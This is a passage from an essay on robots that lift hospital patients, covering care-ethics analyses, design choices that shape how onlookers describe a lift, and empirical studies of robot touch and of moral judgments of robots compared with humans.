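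Her definition of reciprocity is strict, in that a care practice requires the person receiving care to respond with intention. She says that an infant or a person in a coma can't do this, although both need and deserve care. Taken literally, this means lifting an unconscious patient isn't a care practice. That is awkward, because a patient who can't object is the easiest to handle like cargo.

*Understanding the complexity of care in context*, an undated talk by van Wynsberghe, applied the four elements to lifting in a nursing home. She compared two Japanese machines with the ordinary mechanical hoist, which a nurse operates by remote control. RI-MAN, from the research institute RIKEN, represented a robot that lifts by itself. HAL (Hybrid Assistive Limb), from the company Cyberdyne, is a powered exoskeleton, a frame that the nurse wears and that takes some of the weight while she lifts. The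 table shows who or what supplies each element in her analysis.

| Element | Ordinary hoist | RI-MAN | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | The nurse, who may be watching the remote control instead of the patient | The robot | Nurse and patient together |
| Responsibility | Nurse and hoist | The robot | Nurse and exoskeleton |
| Competence | The hoist, for angle, speed and duration, but not socially | The robot | Nurse and exoskeleton |
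| Reciprocity | The nurse, who is present and decides when to lift | The robot | Nurse and patient together |

Van Wynsberghe concluded that HAL was ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes. With RI-MAN, the patient would place her trust in the robot and might not trust the human carer later, when it mattered. Van Wynsberghe suggested RI-MAN for the home, presumably because a person living at home has less need to build trust with a nurse.

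The case against a lifting robot is weaker when the robot is compared with a hoist than with an unhurried lift by a kind nurse, which the ward may have abandoned years ago. As van Wynsberghe describes the hoist, the patient hangs high in the air with nobody touching her while the nurse looks at the remote control. A robot that held her lower might improve on this, since the nurse could stand beside her and look her in the face.

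HAL's good result also depends on what the four elements leave out. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* criticizes the method for neglecting emotional labour, the managing of feelings that is part of a carer's job. The exoskeleton may protect the nurse's back, but she still has to be patient and cheerful at every lift. Wearing a machine can also change how others see her. When researchers at Tampere University had nurses wear exoskeleton vests, some of the nurses feared that patients would find them robot-like. A designer might choose an exoskeleton so that onlookers see a nurse helping a patient, but they might still see a robot.

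The philosophers also disagree less about autonomous robots than they might appear to in the table. Parviainen and Pirhonen argue that robots can take care of elderly patients but can't care about them, and that touch is a three-way relation between caregiver, patient and machine, so their view also requires a person to stay at the bedside.

### What became of the lifting robots

The robot in the running case resembles a line of RIKEN machines. RI-MAN appeared in 2006. Its successor, RIBA, could lift a person of up to 61 kilograms from a bed to a wheelchair and back, according to RIKEN's *New robot to reduce burden on care facilities* (2009). That weight limit would have excluded many adults.

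Robear followed in February 2015. It had the face of a polar bear cub, could lift 80 kilograms and ran for about four hours on a charge. TechCentral.ie reported that it still needed a person to control it, either by guiding its arm or through a tablet. In van Wynsberghe's terms, the two methods differ because a nurse who guides the arm stays close and can watch the patient, while a nurse with a tablet has the same problem as one with a hoist's remote control.

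RIKEN had a strong practical case for Robear. Care staff lifted patients from bed to wheelchair about 40 times a day on average, and the work was a major cause of back pain. Yet RIKEN (2015) said at the launch that no care facility was using a robot for it. *Japan's Robear* (2015) reported that the project's leader, Toshiharu Mukai, hoped for a commercial robot before long, but he told TechCentral.ie that it would have to be much simpler and cheaper, with only two or three motors. The research centre closed at the end of March, about five weeks after the launch, and the project ended with it. Nearly eight years later, MIT Technology Review (2023) still included Robear among Japan's well-known care devices, with a photograph from a press demonstration.

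No single machine has taken its place. Researchers have instead worked on devices that help a nurse who keeps her hands on the patient:

- Exoskeletons spare the nurse's muscles, but handling patients is more delicate than handling objects, and *A Review of Exoskeletons Considering Nurses* (2022) found that existing models left some of nurses' needs unmet. Kowalski, Gliesche and colleagues, in *Handling Comparison between a Human and a Patient Simulator*, add that a nurse has to put one on before she can use it, and that it can't replace a second nurse.
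- A robot arm at the bedside can share the work. In the tests behind *Providing physical relief for nurses by collaborative robotics*, good lifting technique reduced the strain on the spine without any robot, and the robot relieved people who couldn't use that technique. They were moving a patient simulator.
- Kurata, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental investigation of a powered lifting assistance device*, hung the weight from two cables and had the caregiver steer by touching the person directly. Changes in the tension of the cables indicate where she wants to go. Four physical therapists and eight people with no experience of moving patients tried it on a dummy.

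The cable device comes closest to the division that Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe had in mind, because the machine carries the weight while the caregiver touches the patient. The experiment used a dummy, so it couldn't show whether a patient would feel cared for. The change of direction also shouldn't be credited to ethics alone, since a device that leaves the difficult handling to a nurse is probably easier to build.

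Hospitals can already buy exoskeletons, and the trade publication Exoskeleton Report has a guide to help them choose one. But Asia Times (2026) found a large gap in Japan between staged demonstrations of care robots and everyday care. The same article mentions an upcoming trial of humanoid robots for baggage handling at Tokyo's Haneda airport.

### Changing the description by design

A designer can't choose what onlookers will say, but can make some descriptions more natural than others. Suppose the robot in the hospital room slides its arms under the patient's back and thighs and lifts her in ten seconds. It doesn't ask first, and it makes no sound except for its motors. The nurse stands at the foot of the bed with a tablet. An onlooker would plausibly say the robot is moving her, much as it might move a load. A team can guess how changing one feature of this lift at a time would affect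 that description, but would have to check those guesses with real onlookers.

People are more likely to call a lift "grabbing" if it takes four seconds, because grabbing is partly a matter of suddenness. A thirty-second lift gives the patient time to get used to the arms, which makes it easier to call the action "helping her up". The extra time has to come before the arms take her weight, because if she spends it in mid-air, she looks like cargo on a crane. At RIKEN's figure of 40 lifts a day, 20 more seconds per lift would add about 13 minutes a day.

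Even at the same speed, it matters where the robot's arms touch a patient. A robot that held her by the wrist or upper arm would seem to be grabbing her, because police officers hold people that way to take them away. Putting its arms under her back and knees avoids this problem but may suggest that the robot is carrying her like a baby, which she may like no better. If she can hold on to the robot, she is visibly taking part, and it is more natural to say that the robot is helping her. In a RIKEN video that TechCentral.ie describes, for example, the men whom Robear lifts hug its head.

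If the robot asks "Shall I lift you now?" and waits for the patient's nod, the lift is hard to describe as "grabbing". Asking and then lifting her without her agreement is worse than not asking, because an onlooker can then say that the robot ignored her. Participants in *Towards human-centered AI and robotics to reduce hospital falls*, a study of toileting in hospital, wanted a robot to stop mid-movement if a patient said "stop" or "ow". One said the robot would have to tell her what it was doing as it did it.

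The nurse's behavior can change how an onlooker describes the lift, even when the robot does the same thing. If she stands at the patient's shoulder and holds the patient's hand, an onlooker would probably say that she is using a machine to help the patient up. If she stays at the foot of the bed, looking at the tablet, she would seem to be operating equipment with a person in it. If she leaves the room, the onlooker can only describe the robot as helping or grabbing the patient, and a jerk that would have looked like a technical fault with her present may look like rough treatment.

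Finally, the robot can speak. It can give the patient information she can use, such as "I'm going to raise your shoulders first." An announcement like "Transfer starting, please stand clear" addresses everyone except her and makes her sound like cargo. Constant encouragement could easily sound patronizing, since people talk that way to small children.

These choices affect one another. A polite question, for example, may help a lot in a slow lift but hardly at all in one that takes four seconds. Even with only two options for each choice, there are 32 possible lifts. In a Delft thesis, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, 20 care receivers, caregivers and managers compared robot behaviours and made different value judgements about the same behaviours in different care settings. A lift that looks like help in a rehabilitation clinic, where patients are working to stand up again, might look like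 cargo handling on a crowded ward.

### Which description is correct

One movement can have many true descriptions, but others can be false, so the designer still has to consider which ones are true. "Grabbing her" implies that the robot took hold of the patient suddenly or without permission. If it asked, waited for her nod and moved slowly, an onlooker who says "grabbing" is mistaken, perhaps because they missed the question. "Helping her up" is false if she wanted to stay in bed.

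The people involved know different things about the lift. The nurse knows what it is for. It is mostly up to the patient to say whether they agreed to it and whether it hurt. Neither has the final say on whether it looked rough, and an onlooker can see that better than a patient whose face is against the robot's shoulder. No expert or majority has to choose one correct description, because most of the work is finding out which descriptions the facts support.

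"Moving a load" and "helping her up" can both pass this test, because the robot moves 60 kilograms from a bed to a chair and also helps a woman who wants her lunch. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe are right that the facts don't determine which description matters more. The ward can use the patient's view to guide how it lifts her, but other people aren't obliged to share that view. If she regards the lift as transport and her neighbour still finds it cold, the designers can treat the neighbour's reaction as information about how the lift looks without concluding that the lift wronged anybody.

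### Steering without deceiving

Designers have long tried to influence how people describe robots. RIKEN's team voted for Robear's bear-cub look from several options, and Mukai said it was meant to give an impression of "strength, geniality and cleanliness", as *Japan's Robear* reports. The robot was strong and staff could keep it clean, but it was not genial, because a motor-driven machine cannot be friendly.

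Sometimes the effect is accidental. *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* describes a remotely operated humanoid robot that visited a neurology ward. It had to wear a protective gown, which didn't fit. A patient teased the robot that the white gown suited it and that it should wear it more often, and the researchers thought the gown made it seem like a novice nurse. The teasing suggests that this patient was enjoying a joke about a machine, so calling the gown a deception would be odd.

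A reasonable test of a description is whether onlookers would still accept it if they knew how the robot worked. "It asked her first" passes if the robot asks and then really waits for an answer, because the robot has changed what it does, and learning about the software gives people no reason to take the description back. "I'll stop if you say stop" passes if the arms do stop. "I care about you" fails, because the listener would no longer accept it once she understood the machine. Presenting a robot as independent while somebody steers it from a tablet also fails, and it hides the person who should answer for a mistake.

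One objection is that the test is too strict, because many polite phrases aren't meant literally. A ticket machine's "thank you" deceives no one, even though the machine isn't grateful. That seems right, so the designers have to consider how different people will understand the robot. A patient's daughter will understand a bear's face as decoration, but the patient, if she has dementia, may take it for a living animal that likes her and hold on to it for that reason. If she would be frightened to learn what was really holding her, the face is keeping her calm by misleading her, and the designers should first look for another way to calm her, such as a nurse's hand on her shoulder.

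## What people think when a robot touches or handles someone

When a robot lifts a patient, she feels its arms, while her daughter and the nurse only see them. The patient in the other bed also watches, and probably imagines being lifted herself. Researchers have had robots touch people, shown people a robot touching someone else, and asked people to imagine working with such a robot. The results partly agree, but most come from studies of touches far lighter than a lift.

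### Caregivers judge a lifting robot

The most direct evidence about lifting comes from *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), in which Londoño, Baumann and colleagues surveyed 298 people, 152 living in the United States and 146 in Mexico or Chile. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. The researchers call the participants caregivers, but the entry requirement was professional experience or affiliation in healthcare, so the sample could include people who don't provide care, such as hospital accountants.

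Each participant judged four kinds of robot in random order: one that delivers supplies, one that helps patients into bed, one that measures vital signs such as blood pressure, and a wearable exoskeleton that helps patients walk. The example of a robot that helps patients into bed was Robear, RIKEN's bear-faced machine. For each kind, participants read a short description and watched a short clip, then answered questions on seven-point scales. Londoño and colleagues don't say whether the Robear clip showed it lifting an actual patient.

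Some of the scales came from the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, a successor to the technology acceptance model. They measured how useful participants thought the robot would be in their jobs, how much they would like working with it, how confident they would be in using it, and whether they expected to use it in the next year or two. Two more questions covered their overall opinion of the robot and whether they would support its introduction in healthcare.

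The scale most relevant to norms measures ethical judgement and comes from the Cognitive-Affective-Normative model. Participants rated the robot's behaviour in the clip between seven pairs of opposites. Some pairs, such as "unethical" and "ethical", measured the participant's own moral opinion. Others covered whether her family would accept the behaviour, whether it was culturally acceptable, and whether it violated an "unwritten contract". These come close to measuring social norms, because they concern what other people would accept. Londoño and colleagues averaged all seven ratings, so a low score doesn't show whether a nurse objected to the robot herself or expected her family to.

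The table gives the average scores on three of the scales.

| Robot | Ethical judgement: US | Ethical judgement: Mexico and Chile | Overall rating: US | Overall rating: Mexico and Chile | Intention to use: US | Intention to use: Mexico and Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers supplies | 6.11 | 6.21 | 5.84 | 6.21 | 4.85 | 3.67 |
| Helps patients into bed | 5.82 | 6.15 | 5.46 | 6.10 | 4.35 | 3.74 |
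| Measures vital signs | 5.85 | 6.07 | 5.73 | 6.09 | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Helps patients walk | 6.16 | 6.45 | 6.07 | 6.59 | 4.34 | 3.55 |

Participants approved of all four robots. They rated the robot that helps patients into bed lower on ethics than the walking aid (by 0.323 points, p < .001) and the supply robot (by 0.178 points, p = .029). These differences were statistically significant but small, and the kind of robot accounted for about 1.6 per cent of the variation in ethical scores. An average near 6 out of 7 does not suggest opposition to robots that lift people.

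The exoskeleton got the highest ethical scores even though it is strapped to the patient, and the robot that measures vital signs did no better than the one that lifts. People therefore don't seem to object simply to a robot handling a patient's body. Londoño and colleagues suggest that people see the exoskeleton as supporting a patient's own movement, whereas the other two seem to do a caregiver's job. If so, a lifting robot might gain approval by letting the patient do part of the work, for example by holding on and pushing with her legs. This is a guess, because the survey didn't ask about such a robot.

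Fear of accidents is another possible explanation. Participants could also answer open questions about their reasons, the risks they saw and the ethical issues for developers to consider. They often worried that the lifting robot might malfunction, hurt a patient or drop her. One asked whether the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer would be responsible if it failed during a transfer. Another said she would have to watch the robot throughout a rather slow movement and could lose time on a busy ward. This may help explain why participants rated the lifting robot about 0.3 points less useful than each of the robots that deliver supplies or measure vital signs.

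The participants disagreed about dignity. One thought that patients might feel a loss of dignity if a machine rather than a person moved them. Others thought that a robot could protect dignity by sparing patients from being exposed and dependent in front of somebody else. This resembles the disagreement between the patient and her daughter, except that here people in healthcare are on both sides. In the shared hospital room, the robot would only partly spare the patient from being seen, since the nurse still supervises and the neighbour can still see the bed.

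Londoño and colleagues pooled the answers from Mexico and Chile, so the figures can't show how those two countries differ. As a group, the Latin American participants found the robots more useful, liked them more and judged them slightly more ethical than the US participants did, but they were less likely to expect to use one. The researchers attribute this to cost, which came up often in the Latin American answers. A nurse who admires the robot but works in a hospital that can't afford it has to give a low score when asked whether she expects to use one in the next 12 months, so her score is a poor measure of whether she approves of it.

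In their open answers, people also meant different things by fairness. Americans tended to think of algorithms that treat some patients worse than others, while Mexicans and Chileans thought of hospitals too poor to buy a robot. Both groups doubted that robots belonged in psychiatric or children's wards, where patients might not understand what a robot was and might be frightened by it.

For the hospital room, the survey is most useful for predicting what staff will say. It doesn't show what bystanders think, because participants answered as people who might work with the robot, and nobody asked them to imagine being a patient in the next bed. They had also just read that such robots help prevent injuries and make patient handling safer and more efficient. If onlookers' judgements depend on how they describe the action, this favourable description, which the daughter at the window won't have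 read, may have influenced the participants' answers.

### Being touched

In *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context*, Chen, King and colleagues (2013) had a robot called Cody wipe the forearms of 56 students at Georgia Tech. Each student lay on a hospital bed in a simulated hospital room. The experimenters had said that Cody would mimic nursing tasks with gestures, so the students didn't expect it to touch them. Over about seven seconds, Cody reached out and lowered a flat hand, covered with a piece of towel, onto the forearm. It slid the hand 14 centimetres along the arm and back, then withdrew it. On average it pressed with 2.4 newtons, about the weight of a 250-gram pack of butter.

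Cody moved the same way for every student, but it told half of them that it was cleaning them and the other half, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." One of the 28 students in the cleaning group would have preferred Cody not to touch them, compared with ten of the 28 in the comforting group. The cleaning group also rated the touch as more necessary, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 2.9. This is good evidence that people judge the same movement differently depending on how they understand it, and that they are warier of a machine that offers comfort than of one that does a job.

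Chen and colleagues excluded six other students from the analysis for misunderstanding what Cody was trying to do. That makes sense in an experiment about perceived purpose, but staff using such a robot on a ward would still have to consider the patients who misunderstand it.

All 56 students let the robot Cody touch them a second time, but they reported less positive feelings than after the first, perhaps because the novelty may have worn off. It would soon wear off for a patient whom a robot lifts every day, too, so first impressions could overstate how much patients will like the robot after a month.

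Cody spoke to half the students before touching them and to the other half afterwards. The students it spoke to beforehand felt less calm and were more inclined to wish it had not touched them, although Chen and colleagues had expected the warning to help. Only the difference in calmness remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In written comments, 15 of the 56 students asked for some kind of warning. Eleven of them had not received one, and three of the four who had been warned said that Cody's voice startled them.

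The result with Cody seems to count against having a robot speak before it lifts somebody, but it is weak evidence against asking for consent, because Cody announced what it would do and went ahead without waiting for an answer. In the comforting version, the warning didn't mention touch. The result is stronger evidence against a sudden loud voice from a robot that has been silent. The students' skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rose at Cody's first action, whether it spoke or moved its arm, so a slow, visible approach may itself have served as a warning.

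In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 healthy adults closer to the patient's age, between 68 and 88, all but three of them women. Each participant walked along a ten-metre path on a quiet hospital floor in Heidelberg with the humanoid robot TIAGo Pro, which an experimenter steered by remote control while walking two metres behind. They did this in four ways: without contact, with a hand on the robot's wrist, with linked arms, and with their forearm resting on the robot's. The robot offered its arm and waited for the participant to make contact.

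Participants rated resting a forearm on the robot highest, at an average of 8.9 out of 10. Walking without contact averaged 8.6, holding the wrist 8.5 and linking arms 7.4. Participants found linked arms uncomfortable and too rigid. Many didn't know where to put their arm, and often only pretended to hold on. They also walked nearly as far from the robot as linked arms allowed, which the researchers took as a sign of distrust.

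Leven and colleagues conclude that older adults prefer gentle, stable touch to guidance without contact. Participants' ratings of safety and trust lean that way, but walking without contact came second in the overall marks, and the researchers report no significance tests for those marks. Skin conductance suggested slightly more stress with linked arms or a resting forearm than without contact, but only when the researchers used sitting as the baseline. Warmth from the robot's surface may also have affected the sensors. Leven and colleagues report that Willemse and van Erp (2018), in *Social Touch in Human–Robot Interaction*, found that a robot's touch reduced physiological stress during a frightening film. Whether robot touch calms people probably depends a good deal on what else is happening.

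Most of the lessons for a lifting robot are about its arms. Leven's participants suggested softer or cushioned arms, and many liked the unplanned warmth from the motors. A designer would struggle to learn this from people who had never touched the robot.

But the participants could walk unaided and let go whenever they liked, so they had more choice than the patient being lifted. Leven and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Piezzo and Suzuki, who let four older people in a nursing home choose whether to touch a robot while walking with it, and only one did. People who accept contact when an experiment calls for it might still avoid it if they had a choice.

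### Watching a robot touch somebody else

The daughter's position is closer to that of participants in video experiments. In *Observing Robot Touch in Context*, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) showed each of 332 Americans one of eight short films set in an office. In each film, a person is typing information into a computer when the screen goes black, and PR2, a large two-armed robot, responds. It says either "That's OK, I know how to fix this" or "What did you do?", and either touches the person gently on the back or doesn't. The person is a man in half the films and a woman in the other half.

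Viewers thought better of the robot's attitude towards a person when it touched that person, even if it also scolded them. For example, they thought it tried harder to be fair and went further out of its way to help. On a five-point scale, their confidence in the robot's skills rose from 3.28 to 3.92 when it touched the man, but slipped from 3.79 to 3.69 when it touched the woman. Arnold and Scheutz wonder whether the robot's male-sounding voice made viewers see a man touching a woman at work. If so, the voice a hospital gives its robot could affect how a daughter feels about watching it lift her mother, particularly when her mother is in a nightgown.

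Arnold and Scheutz wanted to know what viewers thought of the robot itself, so they asked about its qualities and not about whether the touch was appropriate. Their experiment therefore can't show that viewers approved of the touch, since people can think well of someone and still object to where he put his hand.

In *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022) showed 163 Americans films of a robot examining a young male patient. In one film the robot took his temperature, and in another it comforted him after he mentioned his migraines. Some viewers saw the robot hold his wrist or pat his arm, while others saw the same scenes without contact. The robot was either Nao, a small humanoid, or Stretch, which looks much more like a machine.

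Viewers thought it far more appropriate for the robot to touch the patient to take his temperature (an average of 7.32 on a nine-point scale) than to comfort him (4.50, slightly below the midpoint). Yet viewers who saw the robot touch the patient rated it warmer and more competent than viewers who saw no touch. The gains were small and were clear only for the Nao robot. Touch did not significantly change ratings of the quality of care. A company that asked only whether its robot seemed warm might therefore add a pat on the shoulder that many onlookers would consider out of place.

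Designers can still learn from Mazursky and colleagues that onlookers are likely to be more comfortable with contact when they can see what it is for. Before the robot reaches for the patient to lift her, the wheelchair could already be beside the bed, so that the daughter and the neighbour can tell where she is going. A pat on the shoulder afterwards would be riskier.

### The robot in the living room

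In these films the robot is alone with one person. The hospital room holds four people, and a touch can change how they treat one another. Arnold and Scheutz's *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017) had already raised this possibility in an invented scene. Its domestic robot can pat people on the shoulder, give them a high five and play its manufacturer's jingle. The robot plays a clapping game with a child, and as the game speeds up, the child makes a mistake and pushes the robot in frustration. The parent angrily pulls the child away. The robot recognizes that the child is upset, shows a game on the screen in its chest, and invites the child to sit in its warm lap.

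The robot's invitation may comfort the child and hurts nobody, but it comes just when the parent and child need to sort something out. The parent may have wanted the child to calm down first, or may have been about to apologize for pulling so hard. If the child climbs into the robot's lap, the parent has to give up on that or drag the child away again. If this happens every week, the child might learn to go to the robot after every quarrel. The robot could cause these problems and still score very well on a questionnaire about its warmth.

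Arnold and Scheutz ask what relationships would develop between the child, the parent and the robot, and when a robot's action would weaken the ways people maintain good relationships. They point out that a single laboratory visit can't answer these questions. The scene is made up, so it isn't evidence of how often robots come between parents and children, but designers can look for the problem it describes.

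Suppose the daughter on the ward usually holds her mother's hand while a nurse helps her mother out of bed. The robot's arms now take up that side of the bed, so she has to stand back by the window for safety. Her mother may feel secure, but the daughter has lost one of the few useful things she could do on a visit. This might be partly why she dislikes the robot. Designers could leave a safe place for a visitor to stand beside the patient's head. If the robot can detect that the patient is upset, it could pause and let the daughter or the nurse comfort her instead of patting her itself.

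### What carries over to the lift

Arnold and Scheutz had reason to think that watching touch can substitute for feeling it, because research on touch between people suggests that observers often read its meaning much as the people involved do. Experiments with robots offer some support for this. Chen's students, who felt a touch, and Mazursky's viewers, who only saw one, both preferred a robot that touched people to get a job done over one that touched them for comfort. This agreement is encouraging because the two groups judged different robots nearly ten years apart.

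But the argument concerns what a touch means, and a patient also feels pressure, heat and hard edges. Six of Chen's students remarked on how lightly Cody had touched them. An onlooker couldn't have seen that, and might well have thought the big metal arm looked rough. With linked arms, an onlooker could instead mistake an awkward touch for a comfortable one. Someone watching Leven's participants from the end of the corridor might have seen an old woman strolling arm in arm with a friendly robot, without realizing that she was unsure where to put her elbow.

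Nakane and colleagues tried to measure the sense of security from video. Leven and colleagues report that viewers compared a film of a robot guiding someone by the hand with one in which it guided them without contact, and thought holding hands looked more secure. That helps a hospital predict what visitors will think of hand-holding, but it can't show whether the hand is comfortable. Lehmann (2022), in *Hey, robot! An investigation of getting robot's attention through touch*, mentions another video experiment, in which viewers rated strokes from a Nao robot's hand as not significantly more pleasant than strokes from a plastic tube. Perhaps Nao's touch is no more pleasant than a tube's, or perhaps viewers can't tell from a film.

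Imagined contact is an even less reliable guide to how a lift feels, because people must fill in the details themselves. Someone who pictures steel arms may expect pain, and someone who has just read about safer patient handling may expect a smooth ride. But designers can ask people to imagine a robot before building it, which is a large advantage. Experienced nurses can also draw on thousands of lifts done by hand, so designers should take them seriously when they predict that somebody will have to stand and watch the machine. Nurses have much less basis for predicting whether a patient will mind the padding.

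Even good evidence about how people react to touch on a screen doesn't apply directly to a hospital room, and Arnold and Scheutz accept that physical presence might change an observer's judgement. People who watch a film of a stranger have no reason to worry about him afterwards. The daughter knows the patient, can hear her gasp, and may feel she ought to step in. The second patient also worries that the robot may handle her next. Her judgement would probably combine what she sees with what she imagines, and an experiment that separates the two could miss what troubles her.

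Lifting a patient also takes far more force than these touches. Cody pressed on the forearm with 2.4 newtons, and the people who leaned on TIAGo Pro reached about 20 newtons at most. To hold up a 60-kilogram patient, a robot has to support nearly 600 newtons. The patient can't pull away from a lift as she could from a towel on her arm, and a mistake could break her hip. People who tolerate a robot's hand on a wrist may well object when it picks somebody up. Or they might be more forgiving of a lift, because its purpose is obvious, unlike that of a pat.

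None of these studies asked people to judge a robot while they were in the room watching it lift or transfer someone else. The survey by Londoño and colleagues is closest in subject, and the films by Mazursky and colleagues are closest to the onlooker's point of view, but neither tested what the daughter and the neighbour would experience. A hospital considering buying such a robot could fill part of this gap in an afternoon. It could have the robot lift a healthy colleague, with one volunteer in the second bed and another by the window, and then ask each volunteer separately what the robot had just done.

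## Whether robots are held to the same norms as people

An onlooker may say that a robot "helped the patient up", just as she would say of a nurse, but still judge the robot by a different standard. If a patient is sliding out of bed, a nurse may grab her by the shoulders without asking. May a robot do the same? And if the patient is bruised, will people blame the robot as they would have blamed the nurse?

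Whether people hold robots to the same norms as humans depends on which judgement a researcher asks for. People can judge whether an action is permitted before anyone acts, since they need only the rule and the situation. Afterwards they can judge whether the action was wrong. Blame is a judgement of the agent and depends on more factors. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) lists whether the agent broke the norm on purpose, could have avoided doing so, and had good reasons.

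Agreeing that a robot may do something does not settle whether a particular action was wrong or who is to blame for it. Suppose everyone on a ward agrees that the robot may lift patients, and one morning it lifts a woman whose hand is caught in the bed rail. The lift was wrong, but before blaming anyone, most people would want to know whether the robot could have detected the hand and whether the nurse looked before she pressed the button. They might end up blaming the nurse, the manufacturer or nobody. A designer who had asked only whether robots may lift patients would not have learned how people would judge this accident.

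### A runaway train in a coal mine

Much of the evidence comes from a story about a mine, which Malle and colleagues adapted from the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about whether to kill one person to save several. In 2015 they reported two online experiments using the story, with 316 participants in total, the first to compare people's moral judgements of humans and robots.

Komatsu and colleagues use a slightly improved version of the story. A repairman, or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", is inspecting a rail switch when a train carrying four miners loses its brakes and steering. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill all four. If the repairman or robot switches it to a side rail, it will slow down safely but kill a miner working there, who is wearing a headset and can't hear it. Participants first say whether switching the train would be morally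 permissible. They then learn what the repairman or robot did and rate on a slider how much blame the agent deserves, from none to the most possible. Each participant reads about only one agent and one decision.

In the 2015 experiments, people more strongly expected the robot than the man to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more if it did nothing. They generally thought the man was permitted to switch the train, yet they blamed him more for switching it than for letting four people die. They blamed the robot about equally either way. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues add in *Innocence over utilitarianism* that participants thought it more wrong for the robot to do nothing and more wrong for the man to switch the train.

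The difference in what people permitted was small. When Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed data from 127 participants in the first experiment, 73.5 per cent had said the robot was permitted to switch the train, and 65.4 per cent had said so of the man. A gap of that size in so small a sample could easily be chance (p = .36). Komatsu and colleagues also mention unpublished American replications that found no difference. The popular summary, that people want robots to be utilitarian and save as many lives as possible, is therefore based on the least certain part of the result.

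The difference in blame between robots and people has held up better. Across a series of studies with more than 3,000 American participants, it averaged a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), where 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The effect came entirely from cases in which the agent did nothing.

### How well the result has held

Komatsu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Japan, where an earlier study with a somewhat different method had not found the same pattern. They first gave the switch story to 503 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing service. They then gave students in Japan and online participants in the United States a grimmer version, in which the agent can stop the train by opening a chute and dropping a load of coal on the track, but a miner will fall with the coal and die. The table shows the results, with the two countries combined for the chute story.

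| Story | Judgement | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch (Japan) | Say intervening is permissible | 54.8% | 64.7% |
| Switch (Japan) | Average blame for intervening | 38.3 | 36.3 |
| Switch (Japan) | Average blame for doing nothing | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Chute (Japan and US) | Say intervening is permissible | 45.4% | 52.4% |
| Chute (Japan and US) | Average blame for intervening | 41.2 | 42.4 |
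| Chute (Japan and US) | Average blame for doing nothing | 14.3 | 23.7 |

In both stories, people blamed the robot and the human about equally for intervening but blamed the robot more for doing nothing. This gap was modest (d = 0.30 for the switch and 0.36 for the chute). It wasn't statistically significant in the American half of the chute experiment alone, which Komatsu and colleagues attribute partly to the smaller sample. The gap was clearest among people who had said intervening was permissible and then read that the agent hadn't intervened. In both countries, these people gave the robot just under 17 points more blame than the human.

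Permission varied more between the countries than blame did. In the chute story, 50.6 per cent of Japanese participants would let the robot intervene and 39.7 per cent would let the human. Among Americans, the figures were almost the same, at 54.8 per cent for the robot and 56.8 per cent for the human. A hospital could therefore find that two communities differ in what they allow a robot to do but blame it in much the same way.

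These blame scores leave out people who rejected the idea of judging a robot morally, who made up a quarter of the Americans and 18.7 per cent of the Japanese who read about a robot in the chute experiment. They wrote, for instance, that the robot was only a machine or that its designers were responsible. People raised such objections about four times as often when explaining their blame as when explaining what was permissible. Many people evidently accept that a rule can apply to a robot but find it odd to blame one for breaking it. The daughter at the window may well be one of them.

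The robot's appearance matters too, though it isn't clear how. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found the asymmetry in three more studies. According to Sundvall and colleagues, it held only for robots that didn't look human, and people judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a person. But Sundvall and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which people considered decisions by robots with human-like faces less moral than the same decisions by humans or by robots without such faces. Giving the lifting robot a face therefore may not lead people to judge it as they would a nurse.

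A more basic problem is that saving the most lives in the mine scenario always requires acting, so people who seem to want utilitarian robots may just be less tolerant of inaction from a robot than from a person. This may be because they can imagine why a person would freeze at the thought of killing someone, but not why a machine would. Sundvall and colleagues suggest that an idle robot makes people wonder why anyone gave it the job.

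One study used a story in which doing nothing isn't an option. Two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, leaving all three in the sea. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the two drunks or the fisherman. The study included eight experiments with 3,752 participants in total. In the first, people thought worse of the robot for saving the two drunks than for saving the fisherman, but made no such distinction for the human lifeguard. A web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern. When everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally at fault, people instead preferred the robot to save two.

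Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly than they hold humans to whichever norm stands out in the situation. This explains more of the evidence than the idea that robots have a utilitarian ethic of their own, and it is more useful for a hospital, where nobody has to choose between one death and four. On this view, the second patient would apply the familiar rule about the curtain to the robot and be less willing to overlook a breach than if a person had committed it. However, the experiments did not test rules about curtains, and a rule about modesty might work differently from one about saving lives.

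### When a nurse overrules a patient

A closer comparison comes from *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, a Finnish study by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues. Participants read a story set in 2035 in which a patient refuses to take medicine, and a doctor has told the nurse to make sure the patient takes it. The nurse, either a human or an advanced robot, has reason to think the medicine isn't strictly necessary. The nurse then either medicates the patient by force or leaves the patient alone. Participants rated the decision on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane, each on a seven-point scale.

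In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a public library rated a human nurse and a robot nurse equally when the nurses respected a patient's refusal. When the nurses used force, the robot scored about one point lower than the human. Participants also preferred nurses who respected the refusal over nurses who forced the patient.

Laakasuo and colleagues ran three more experiments to see whether something else explained the gap. They described the nurse as either competent or bad at the job (981 participants), had the patient either live or die afterwards (267), and made the supervising doctor either a human or an AI (500). Some of these details affected people's judgments, but in each experiment the choice to use force affected their opinion of the robot nurse more than of the human nurse. So neither a belief that robots are clumsy nor a reaction to a patient's death fully explains the gap.

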